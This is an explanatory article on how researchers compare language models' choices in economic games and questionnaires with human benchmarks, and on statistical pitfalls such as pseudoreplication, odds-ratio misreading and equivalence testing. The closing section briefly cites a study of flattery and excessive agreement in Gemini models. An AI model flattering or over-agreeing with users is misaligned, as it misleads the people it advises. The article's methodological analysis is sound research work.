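# Comparing the social preferences of language models with human benchmarks: measures and pitfalls

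## The games, tests and purposes behind the comparison

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2023, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have given these models games about dividing money, personality questionnaires and small dilemmas about friends and colleagues, all originally designed for people, and compared their answers with human ones. The averages often agree, but they can do so for many reasons. It is harder to tell whether the model also shares what lies behind the human average: the differences between people, the rules they follow and the trade-offs they make.

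Camerer and Fehr's *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* defines social preferences as how people rank different allocations of payoffs to themselves and others, and calls people self-interested if they do not care about others' outcomes. In behavioural terms, a social preference is the weight that a decision-maker's choices give to other people's outcomes, to fairness or to reciprocity (answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm). This definition can apply to a model as well as a person because it refers only to choices and leaves open whether the decision-maker feels anything. A disposition, such as empathy or assertiveness, is a broader tendency to respond in a certain way across social situations. For example, giving a stranger half of $100 reveals something about a social preference, whereas a person who regularly speaks up in meetings and asks for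 a pay rise has an assertive disposition.

### Five games

Economic games reduce a social situation to a few players, a few options and a payoff for each outcome. In *Economic Games*, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) give a practical reason for preferring them to surveys, which is that players can earn real money. A player who wants to look generous has to give some of that money up, while anyone can claim to be generous on a survey for free. Researchers usually compare players' choices with those of a purely selfish player, who cares only about their own payoff and expects everyone else to do the same.

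In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $100 and decides how much of it, g, to give to a second player, who has no say. The dictator keeps 100 − g, so a selfish dictator gives nothing. People give about 30% on average, but Thielmann and colleagues report that roughly a third of people give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the $100 to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would therefore accept any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer the smallest amount possible, which is $1 if offers must be in whole dollars. Human proposers offer about 40%, and human responders almost always reject offers below 10%.

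In a simple version of the trust game from Thielmann and colleagues, the first player (the trustor) can keep their money and finish with 3, or send it to the second player (the trustee), in which case it grows. The trustee then either shares, which gives each player 6, or keeps everything, which gives the trustee 12 and the trustor 0. Solving the game starts with the trustee's choice. A selfish trustee would keep everything, so a trustor who expects this sends nothing, and neither player gets the 6 that sharing would have given them. When people can choose any amount and the money sent is tripled, trustors typically send half of what they have and trustees return a little over a third of what they receive.

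A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used a version with four players who each hold 20 points and choose how much to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever contributed it. Player i therefore earns

20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

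A player who contributes a point loses a net 0.6 points, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player finishes with 32 points if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. One free-rider among three full contributors gets 44 while the others get 24, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing around half their points, and their contributions fall over the rounds.

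The prisoner's dilemma presents the same conflict with two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the example from Thielmann and colleagues, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (7 rather than 5, or 3 rather than 1). Two selfish players will both defect and get 3 each, although they would each get 5 if both cooperated.

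A choice that departs from the selfish one shows that something besides the player's own payoff influenced it, or that the player made a mistake, but it seldom shows what the other influence was. A proposer may offer half in the ultimatum game out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma may want the other player to do well, or may want the largest joint total. Telling such motives apart usually takes two games. In the generosity game, for instance, the dictator's own payoff is fixed and the dictator sets only the recipient's. A person who keeps everything in the ordinary dictator game but gives the maximum in the generosity game was greedy, not spiteful. Models' choices are just as ambiguous, and repeating one game many times does not remove the ambiguity.

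### Questionnaires and situational judgment tests

In a self-report questionnaire, respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and the ratings are combined into a score for a trait. In a situational judgment test, respondents read about a realistic situation and choose between courses of action. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turns questionnaire statements into situational judgment tests in which a user seeks advice. The model being tested answers freely, and another model sorts each answer into one of two actions.

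### How a model yields data

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, show the standard procedure. They gave the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 a written description of each game, called the prompt. For the dictator game, they told the model that it was paired with another player and that "Your role is to decide how to divide $100", and asked for a single amount in square brackets. They ran the prompt 30 times in separate sessions, so that no answer could influence the next, and extracted the amounts. No money changed hands. A model gives up nothing by looking generous, so the case for paid games does not apply when a model plays, and its answer is closer to a person's reply to a hypothetical question.

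Separate sessions can produce different answers because a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how the draw treats those probabilities. If pᵢ is the model's original probability for token i, the probability at temperature T is

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, which the software picks every time when T is near zero, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Raising the temperature, as researchers sometimes do to get a human-looking spread of answers, may not produce one. Suppose a model puts 99.99% on giving $50 and 0.01% on giving $40, each amount being one token. Doubling the temperature to 2 raises the probability of the $40 answer to about 1%, but nearly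 every answer is still $50, whereas a large group in a human sample gives nothing.

Brousse and Radpour (2026) ran into this in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. Their task was linguistic rather than social. In it, 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B rated, from 1 to 5, the ability of a person described in sentences containing "even" or "only". They sampled the model 20 times per sentence and layout at temperature 1. For the "only" sentences, people averaged 4.31, with the usual variation, while the model answered 5 every time. They also varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, and the model's answers barely changed.

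The way a model was trained also matters. It first learns to continue documents, many of them from the internet. The result is a base model, which responds to the rules of a game by carrying on the text, perhaps with a player's answer and perhaps with more rules. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant or to reason, often by having people rank its answers and rewarding the kind that rank highly. The chatbots in most comparisons are post-trained models of this kind. Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned its models for these particular games, but a model that has learned to be helpful to strangers may well carry that helpfulness into a dictator game, as Liang (2025) suspects in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*.

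### One subject or many

Human results in these games mostly come from one choice per person, so their spread reflects differences between people. Thirty runs of one model produce data that looks the same, but its spread reflects variation within a single subject, as it would if one person answered thirty times. Mei and colleagues make this point about their own chatbots. In their dictator game, GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in every session, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is unlike an individual human, who might be just as consistent.

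Pseudoreplication means analysing repeated measurements of one subject as though they came from independent subjects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in a session to a participant who reads 40 sentences in a reading experiment. Each supplies 40 observations of a single subject. Running the dictator prompt 3,000 times instead of 30 would show more precisely how one version of GPT-4 responds to that prompt, but it would provide no information about other models. A significance test that counted the runs as 3,000 participants would greatly understate the uncertainty.

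How a model's answers should vary depends on what the model is meant to represent. Liang distinguishes three possibilities. A model might represent one typical person, in which case its answers need not vary much. It might represent a whole population, with each answer a random draw from it, though the 2023 chatbots fall far short of that. Or it might be able to imitate many different people when given persona prompts, each of which describes a person and asks for that person's answer. A researcher who treats the model as a population or as a series of imitated people is using differences between its answers to represent differences between people, and whether they match the real differences has to be tested.

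### Three purposes

Researchers compare models with people for at least three purposes, and they do not always say which one they have in mind.

One purpose is to replace human participants. Simulated subjects cost little, and researchers can use them in experiments that would be too expensive or unethical with people. This purpose requires the closest match between models and people. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, requires a simulation to reproduce the relevant human distributions or experimental effects, even when the prompt wording, task design or human population changes. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, doubts that models can replace people in strategic games. In the published comparisons that Teo collects, models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to the textbook solution than people. The direction of the difference is fairly consistent,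 but Teo could rarely extract its size, and many of the models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

Another purpose is to describe how a model behaves, using the human data as a scale. A mismatch between the model and humans doesn't undermine this kind of study, because it is the finding.

The remaining purpose is to judge whether a model behaves well, and the human average may be the wrong target for that. GPT-4's steady $50, for example, would make its forecast useless to a charity piloting a fundraising appeal, because about a third of people in the dictator game give nothing. The same behaviour might suit someone who wanted an even-handed way to split a shared bill.

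Matching human behavior can even count against a model. In the experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), which had 2,658 participants in total, people rated how socially appropriate the same choices were when made by a human and by a model acting for a human. They rated eight of the eleven possible dictator splits as less appropriate from the model, including every split that left the dictator with more than the recipient. A model that gave 30%, the human average, would be making one of those choices. The stricter standard did not extend to rejections in the ultimatum game, where participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer made by a model than one made by a human. Generosity is also not appropriate in every role. A tenant whose software agent negotiates the rent would probably not want it to split the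 difference at once.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compare 20 sampled model answers per scenario with the choices of ten people. They call the comparison a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant's advice should match the split in public opinion. But they see a drawback when a model always takes the same side of a question that divides people evenly, because a single model may be advising millions of users and would nudge them all the same way.

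### Levels of match

A model can agree with people at several levels:

- Average: the model and people give the same amount, or choose an option equally often, overall.
- Distribution: the answers are spread in the same way, including the share at the extremes.
- Response to conditions: a change in payoffs, wording or the other player's behaviour shifts both by a similar amount in the same direction.
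- Individual: the answer predicted for a particular person is the one that person gives.
- Fitted trade-off: a formula fitted to the choices puts the same weight on other people's payoffs relative to one's own.

Agreement at one level guarantees little at the others. Identical distributions have the same average, but distributions with the same average can differ. For example, a model that always gives 30% in the dictator game could match the human average without matching the distribution. A model could also reproduce the human distribution exactly and still be wrong about which people give nothing. Bin Tareaf found a gap of this sort in the public goods game. Eleven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) yielded usable first-round results, and eight of them contributed about as much as people do in that round. None matched human contributions at the end of the game.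 If the study had stopped after the first round, most of the models would have appeared to match people. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

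## Choosing the human benchmark

Testing whether a model behaves like people requires a figure for human behaviour. Bin Tareaf took 40% as the average human offer in the ultimatum game and 20% to 50% as the human range for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. One of the twelve models matched the ultimatum game figure. None fell within the cooperation range, because each cooperated either far more than people do or not at all. Other human figures could have led to a different conclusion, because people's behaviour in these games varies with who plays, when, for how much money and under what instructions.

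### Differences between populations

Much of the human data comes from students, or from adults in Western countries. By contrast, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran the dictator game in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane horticulturalists in Bolivia, wage workers in Accra and a small community in Missouri. They ran the ultimatum game in all but one of these populations. The sum to divide was always one day's local wage. Average giving in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47%, and average ultimatum offers from 25% to 51%. Populations that bought more of their food, instead of growing, hunting or fishing it, tended to give more. The share of food bought accounts for 52% of the variation in average dictator giving between populations.

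In most populations, only about 30 people played the dictator, so chance probably explains part of the range, though it is unlikely to explain the link with markets. A model that always gives half, as GPT-4 did in 2023, is 3 points from the most generous of these populations and 24 points from the least generous.

Cooperation has also changed over time. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, and found a slight rise. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise over a shorter period. An average that includes decades-old experiments may therefore understate how much people cooperate now.

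### Where the human data comes from

Some researchers use data from classroom platforms. Mei and colleagues compared their chatbots with players on MobLab, which teachers use to run economic games in class; Teo puts the number of players at 88,595. Xie, Liu and colleagues, including a MobLab researcher, followed this up with five families of chatbots in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024). These platforms record every choice, so researchers can see the full spread of behaviour as well as the average. But the players are mostly students doing a class exercise, and some may already have learned what a selfish player is supposed to do.

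A meta-analysis pools many experiments, which makes its average more stable than that of a single study. But it also mixes stakes, instructions and populations, so the average may not match how any actual group behaved. Its standard deviation usually describes differences between study averages rather than between individuals. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compares models with a human distribution from a meta-analysis of trust games, in which the average share returned was 37.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If that standard deviation describes differences between study averages, it is too small to represent individual trustees, some of whom return nothing. A model that varied as much as real people do would then look too erratic.

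Other researchers copy a single published experiment. Ferraz et al. (2026) found only one human study that had combined the ultimatum game with the D-Factor, a measure of how far a person pursues their own interests at other people's expense, so they copied its design. Games suit this approach because, as *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) points out, their instructions are simple and easy to turn into a prompt. Copying an experiment gives the model nearly the same task as the human participants, but the benchmark then reflects every peculiarity of one sample, and the published results may be in the model's training data.

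A researcher can also recruit new participants and give them the same text as the model. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) recruited 1,000 people through the site Prolific to answer questions about trusting someone, with 200 people for each of five scenarios. The models had judged 144 combinations of age, gender and religion in each scenario. Human participants were expensive, so the study used only 36 combinations with them, which still left only five or six people per combination. Crowd workers may also get a chatbot to answer for them, which would mix model answers into the human benchmark.

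Text from the web is sometimes used as the human benchmark. It can serve as a baseline for some measures of group bias, but it is not a sample of people's choices, because people decide which episodes to write about. For example, someone who kept all the money instead of sharing it is unlikely to post about it.

### Pay and advice

Because a model earns nothing from its choices, the closest human comparison is with people whose choices do not affect their pay. In a Chinese pilot study for *Psychological Traces of China's Socio-Economic Reforms in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, 54 people whose pay depended on the outcome gave an average of 37.8% in the dictator game, and 57 people whose pay did not gave 35.1%. The difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the pilot gives no sign that pay matters much, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

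The size of the stake may matter more when it varies widely. The same researchers found no clear difference between stakes of 20 and 100 yuan. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) gave 524 biology students a questionnaire with stakes from about $1 to $10,000, and the share the students proposed depended on the amount in both the dictator and ultimatum games. In *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' choices also varied with the stake, and with whether the opponent was a human or an AI. A researcher who tells a model it has $1,000 to divide shouldn't compare its answer with what people did with $10.

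A model's role in the prompt can make a larger difference. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 to advise a player who had €10 to divide. On average, it suggested giving €6.44 in the dictator game and €4.13 in the ultimatum game. People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer. In an earlier study that Schmidt and colleagues cite, the same model played the dictator game itself and gave about as much as people do. The two studies used different prompts, so the change of role may not explain the whole gap.

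People may also recommend more generosity than they practise, so the right benchmark for a model's advice is human advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. Participants divided a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and discussed the decision in a live chat with either a model or another person. Neither kind of advice changed what participants did with real money.

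### A benchmark built from the original instructions

Researchers often take their human benchmark from old experiments and then write new instructions for the model. This is risky because small changes in wording can greatly change what people choose. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, describe six versions of an all-or-nothing dictator game that had identical payoffs and differed only in the verb for the available actions. When the verb was "boost", 5% of people chose the altruistic option, compared with 29% when it was "steal".

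Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol gave models the instructions that the human participants had read, translated into English where necessary. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability* (2025), contains 106 sets of dictator-game instructions from experiments in 12 countries, along with what people did in each experiment. The 2023 preprint had 108 sets from 38 articles. Of those 108, 94 let the dictator give any amount, eight also let the dictator take money from the recipient, and six were all-or-nothing games.

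After each set of instructions, the researchers asked the chatbot to imagine 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place and to estimate how many would make each choice. They converted the estimates into steps of 10% of the money and compared them with the real choices.

In the preprint's 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, close to the 28.3% in a meta-analysis of 616 dictator experiments. GPT-4 predicted 42.4%, and its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94 games. For 41 of the experiments, the researchers could also compare the full distributions:

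| Amount given | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at all three points but got their sizes wrong. Some of the shortfall at half may come from how the researchers converted GPT-4's estimates into steps. For a Finnish experiment with €16, GPT-4 estimated that 250 of the 1,000 people would give between €5 and €9, which it described as about half. The researchers spread those 250 people evenly over four steps, so only 62.5 counted as giving half. The main results held when they left out the 11 sets of instructions that caused this kind of difficulty.

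GPT-4 was less accurate when dictators could take money. People took an average of 16.7%, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give 17.6%. In the all-or-nothing games, it correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it put the rate at 55%. For "boost", it predicted 36.8%, when the real figure was 5%. The published version adds GPT-4o, which also overestimated people's altruism. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing did worse than both GPT models, and none of the four chatbots, all now several generations old, met the benchmark.

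This benchmark matches the game, the wording and the country, while other kinds of human data rarely match all three. Its geographic coverage is still narrow, since more than half of the preprint's instructions came from the United States and Western Europe. It also tests the model's forecasts of human behavior, not the model's own choices. GPT-4 overestimated human generosity, but a model could forecast people perfectly and still give away half its money every time.

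### Majority answers and individual people

When people choose between two answers, as in many social dilemmas, the researcher can compare the model's answer with each person's answer or with the majority answer. Comparing it with the majority answer usually gives a higher score.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured the difference. Their tasks came from political science and involved sorting texts, for example by whether a passage contained negative campaigning. The three researchers and 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, each labelled 100 texts for each of 14 published studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

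α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Comparing the models with the coders' majority label instead of with individual coders raised the models' α by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers had not changed. Comparing the models' majority answer with individual people raised α by 0.07.

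Comparing a model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people can make the model look better than a person when it behaves exactly like one. Suppose each question has two answers, and three people and a model each choose the more natural one 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two people agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and so do the model and any one person. But the majority of the three people chooses the natural answer 89.6% of the time, because two people can outvote the third, so the model agrees with the majority on about 74% of questions. Scoring each person against a majority that includes their own vote makes the model look worse than a person, because people would then score 84%.

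In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), two people agreed on 79.2% of labels, and the best model reached 79.9%. The choice of reference could create a lead of only 0.7 points, so the researchers also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the labels that individual people had given before they settled their disagreements.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

The fairest benchmark is how much people agree with one another, measured in the same way as the model's agreement with individual people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both figures for a model that judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with individual human raters 86.7% of the time (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71), and pairs of human raters agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). People disagreed with each other almost as often as the model disagreed with them, so the model's disagreements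 with raters were not necessarily errors.

A raw score also depends on how clear the questions are. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed most with one another, their average α was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven tasks, the human average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A model with an α of 0.40 would be well below the human level in the clearer tasks and above it in the others. When the researchers rewrote the unclear rules for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.64.

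The choice of people still matters. On texts that were easy for the models, subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, while crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time. Using the crowd workers as the benchmark would therefore set a much lower standard for the model. For averages in economic games, the equivalent benchmark is the gap between two groups of people from the same population who played the same version of the game. If two such groups differ by five points, a model that is five points from one of them is about as close as another group of people would be.

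A model can also exceed this benchmark without reproducing the variation in people's choices. Suppose 60% of people would confront a friend about an unpaid debt and 40% would let it go. Two people chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always chose to confront the friend would agree with a random person 60% of the time, and with the majority every time.

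## Comparing rates and odds ratios

Many tasks that researchers give to models and people have only two possible answers, such as cooperate or defect, or accept or reject an offer. The comparison is then between two percentages, one for the model and one for the human benchmark. Researchers report the gap between them in at least four ways, and the choice of measure can make the same gap look modest or very large.

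### Four measures of one gap

In the prisoner's dilemma of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, cooperated 16% of the time. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₀ = 0.16, the four measures are:

- Difference in rates: p₁ − p₀, which is 79 percentage points.
- Risk ratio: p₁ ÷ p₀, which is 5.9. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.
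- Odds ratio: [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]. GPT-4o's odds of cooperating are 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and o1's are 0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.19, so the odds ratio is about 100.
- Cohen's h: 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀, with the angles in radians, which is 1.87. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Cohen's h is larger for a gap near 0% or 100% than for an equal gap near 50%. For example, h is 0.29 for the step from 1% to 6% and 0.10 for the step from 50% to 55%.

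The risk ratio depends on whether the researcher counts cooperation or defection. GPT-4o cooperated about six times as often as o1, but o1 defected about 17 times as often as GPT-4o (84% against 5%). The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting defection instead of cooperation only inverts it, from about 100 to about 1/100.

Odds ratios are also what logistic regression estimates. This is the standard method for relating a two-way choice to several factors at once, and it has the form

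log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

If x₁ is 1 for the model and 0 for people, then moving from people to the model adds β₁ to the log of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e^β₁. That multiplier is the odds ratio between the two groups when the other factors are equal. The formula assumes that the multiplier is the same whatever the starting rate, but the effect on the rate itself is not. An odds ratio of 1.93 has these effects:

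| Starting rate | New rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7% | 7.7 points | 1.77 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 45.3% | 15.3 points | 1.51 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 74.3% | 14.3 points | 1.24 | 0.31 |

Papers often wrongly describe an odds ratio of 1.93 as "93% more likely". That phrase describes a risk ratio of 1.93, and the risk ratio is lower than that in every row of the table. At a starting rate of 60%, "93% more likely" would mean a new rate of 116%, which is impossible. The two ratios are close only when the choice is rare. For example, an odds ratio of 1.93 raises a rate of 1% to 1.91%, which is a risk ratio of 1.91.

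### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) uses odds ratios to compare models with people. Psychologists have long found that people favour their own groups and distrust others, even when the groups differ only in which abstract painter they prefer. To look for a similar tendency in models, Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models, none newer than early 2024. Another program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The paper defines ingroup solidarity as "We are" sentences being positive more often than "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility as "They are" sentences being negative more often. No money or other benefit is at stake, so the test is closer to measuring disposition than social preference.

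A base model will continue a sentence that starts with "We are". Many chatbots will not, or they produce near-identical sentences about being ready for any challenge. Hu and colleagues therefore gave chatbots a random sentence from the web as context and told them to write a sentence with the required opening. The main results come from the 56 models that could complete "We are" without added context or instructions. Of these, 43 were base models and 13 had some further training.

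For each model, the regression for solidarity was

log odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × (1 if "We are", 0 if "They are") + β₂ × word variety + β₃ × length.

Hu and colleagues included sentence length and word variety (the number of different words in a sentence divided by its total number of words) as rough controls for text quality. The regression for hostility had the same form, with whether a sentence was negative as the outcome and "They are" sentences as the group of interest. For the human benchmark, they took 16,000 sentences with the same openings from four collections of web text that developers use to train models.

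| Odds ratio | 56 models, pooled | Human web text, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ingroup solidarity | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Outgroup hostility | 2.15 | 1.70 |

The paper describes the first of these figures as "93% more likely" and the hostility figure for models as 115% more likely. The actual rates are in the supplement to the preprint of the same title (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023). Across the 56 models, 47.6% of "We are" sentences were positive, compared with 31.8% of "They are" sentences. The difference is 16 percentage points, so "We are" sentences were about 50% more likely to be positive. Negative sentences made up 22.0% of the "They are" group and 11.8% of the "We are" group, so "They are" sentences were about 86% more likely to be negative.

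Models with nearly the same odds ratio can also differ widely in how often they write positive sentences. Meta's LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3, had solidarity odds ratios of 1.94 and 1.96. For LLaMA-7B, the share of positive sentences rose from 45.6% after "They are" to 62.7% after "We are". For davinci, it rose from 21.9% to 35.7%, so even its "We are" sentences were positive less often than LLaMA-7B's "They are" sentences.

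An odds ratio can also make a model look more hostile than its rates do. Hu and colleagues treat LLaMA-13B as an outlier for hostility, with an odds ratio of 7.90, whereas OPT-30B, another Meta model, had an unremarkable 1.87. But only 14.1% of LLaMA-13B's "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 35.9% of OPT-30B's. The gap between "they" and "we" sentences was also slightly smaller for LLaMA-13B, at 12.1 percentage points compared with 13.6. LLaMA-13B's odds ratio is so high because only 2.0% of its "We are" sentences were negative, which makes the ratio's denominator very small.

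The human odds ratios depend on which text is measured. Across the four web collections, they ranged from 1.36 to 1.97 for solidarity and from 1.43 to 2.21 for hostility. In real conversations with chatbots, Hu and colleagues found a hostility odds ratio of 2.58 in the users' own sentences, compared with 1.70 for web text. A model with a hostility odds ratio of 2.5 would therefore be too hostile by the web benchmark but about right by the conversation benchmark. Base models also learn by predicting text much like the web collections, so a rough match with those collections is close to what they are trained to produce.

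Chatbots given the longer instruction mostly had lower odds ratios than base models, and GPT-4's were 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility. Some of this reduction may come from the instruction itself, since the solidarity odds ratio for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was 2.61 with the bare words but 1.29 with the instruction. Training can also raise the odds ratios. When Hu and colleagues further trained 12 versions of small models on tweets by American partisans, the odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.83 to 6.50 for hostility. Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026), a later study of Chinese models, found that training to follow instructions often shrank the gap in sentiment between "we" and "they", but that the gap in toxicity was more persistent.

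### No significant difference is not a match

Hu and colleagues report that 44 of the 56 models had statistically the same ingroup solidarity as humans, and that 42 had similar outgroup hostility. According to the preprint's supplement, they combined each model's sentences with the human ones and added two terms to the regression, one for human sentences and one, with coefficient β₃, for human sentences that begin with "We are". e^β₃ is the human odds ratio divided by the model's, so β₃ is zero when the two are equal. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and counted the model as the same as humans if the p-value was above 0.004.

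This rule let very different models count as human-like. The 44 models that matched humans on solidarity had odds ratios from 1.30 to 2.40, and the 42 that matched on hostility had odds ratios from 1.03 to 3.11. Google's text-bison was at the bottom of the hostility range, with 9.8% of its "They are" sentences and 9.4% of its "We are" sentences negative. LLaMA-7B was at the top, with 11.4% and 3.8%. Hu and colleagues found no significant hostility in six models, but included all six among the 42 whose hostility they called similar to that of humans.

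The strict threshold of 0.004 made a non-significant result more likely. Researchers who run many tests use strict thresholds to avoid reporting differences that are due to chance, but a stricter threshold also makes it easier to claim that two things are the same. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the models and compared them with the human text, the human odds ratio was 0.87 times the models' for solidarity and 0.79 times for hostility, and both differences were significant.

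Small samples cause the same problem in economic games. Mei and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times. If a model cooperates in 12 of 30 runs, its rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30), or about 9 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 18 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%. The result is not significantly different from a human rate of 25%, 37% or 55%, so a researcher could call the model human-like with any of these benchmarks. Running the prompt only ten times would widen the margin and make that claim even easier to reach.

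An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, m, which is the largest difference that would still count as negligible. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least m, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. The usual method is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the model passes at the 5% level when

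(d + m) ÷ SE > 1.645 and (d − m) ÷ SE < −1.645.

For example, suppose the human rate is exactly 40%, the margin is 5 points and a model cooperates in 42% of 1,000 independent runs. The standard error is 1.56 points, so the two results are 7 ÷ 1.56 = 4.5 and −3 ÷ 1.56 = −1.9, and the model passes. With only 30 runs, it would fail even if its observed rate were exactly 40%, because 5 ÷ 8.9 is 0.56. It would need at least 260 runs to pass with that observed rate, and about 820 to have an 80% chance of passing if its true rate were 40%. With 10,000 runs, a rate of 42% would be significantly different from 40% and also equivalent to it within 5 points, because the difference would be real but too small to matter for that purpose.

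The result depends heavily on the margin, which researchers justify in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight high-scoring models, because these models were 30 to 48 points away from the next group, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) based its margin on how much human annotators differ from one another. This ties the margin to actual human variation, but it also makes the test easier for a model to pass when the human data are noisy.

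*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If both the model and the human sample had a rate of 40%, passing with a margin of one percentage point would take about 13,000 people and 13,000 independent runs. Few studies of economic games have nearly that many participants. Bin Tareaf fixed margins in advance, so the eight models that matched people's first-round contributions in the public goods game passed a harder test than the 44 and 42 models in the study by Hu and colleagues.

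### More answers, but no more subjects

These calculations assume independent observations, but repeated runs are independent evidence only about one model and one prompt.

The design effect measures how much this matters. It comes from survey research, where people from the same village tend to give similar answers, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies it to language models. For groups of n answers each,

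design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same group. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts. It reused the prompts across eight versions of the model and three sets of safety instructions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The paper's confidence intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, as it acknowledges in its discussion of limitations.

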